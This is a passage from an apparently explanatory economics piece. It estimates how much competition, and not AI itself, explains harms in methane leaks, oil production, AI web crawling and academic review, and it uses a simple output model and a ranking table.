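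The reply is stronger on leaks. Methane is the main component of natural gas, so a company that stops a leak has more gas to sell. A tonne is worth about $160 when gas costs $3 per million British thermal units, a typical American price in recent years. The US Environmental Protection Agency estimated in 2023 that a tonne released in 2020 did about $1,600 of damage. The company's gain from stopping a leak is therefore about a tenth of the damage, and AI that makes leaks cheaper to find will help only with those the company can fix for less than $160 a tonne. A charge on methane would make many more repairs worthwhile. Congress created one in 2022, but in 2025 it cancelled the rule for collecting the charge and postponed it until 2034.

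Voluntary restraint by one AI company seems to have had little effect. After Greenpeace's report, Google promised to stop building custom AI for oil and gas extraction. The industry had provided about $65 million of Google's cloud revenue in 2019, less than 1% of the total, so the promise put little revenue at risk. Oil companies could still buy from Microsoft and Amazon, which continued to serve them.

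An AI company without rivals would also have sold this software, because oil companies were willing to pay for it. Competition between oil companies matters more. In the earlier model of a product that sells for $100 minus one dollar per unit sold, suppose new software cuts the cost of a unit from $20 to $10. Output rises from 80 to 90 units under unlimited competition, but only from 40 to 45 under a monopolist. Competition would account for half of the 10-unit increase. Real oil markets lie somewhere between these two cases, because OPEC, a group of oil-exporting countries, sometimes agrees to limit output.

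### How much competition explains

The four cases differ in how much harm would remain without competition, and in who the competitors are.

| Rank | Case | Whose competition matters most | What would remain without it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Papers and bug reports | Researchers, job seekers and people who hunt for flaws | Useful work that AI makes faster, and honest mistakes |
| 2 | AI crawlers | AI companies | At least one copy of each site, and repeated visits by careless teams |
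| 3 | Oil and gas | Oil producers | A smaller rise in output, with the same unpaid damage per barrel |
| 4 | Navigation apps | App makers, but only slightly | Nearly all the congestion, because drivers would still choose their own fastest route |

This ranking is a judgement, and the order of the middle two is the least certain. Crawlers come second because competition for data multiplies visits to websites, whereas an oil producer with no competitors would still use AI to lower its costs. But careless crawling could account for more of the load on websites than competition does, in which case oil and gas should come second.

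Rivalry between AI companies is a main cause of the harm only in the case of crawlers. In expert review and oil, AI companies mostly supply tools to people or firms that were already competing, so breaking up or merging the AI companies would change little. A limit on submissions or a charge on methane would instead apply to the customers who use those tools.
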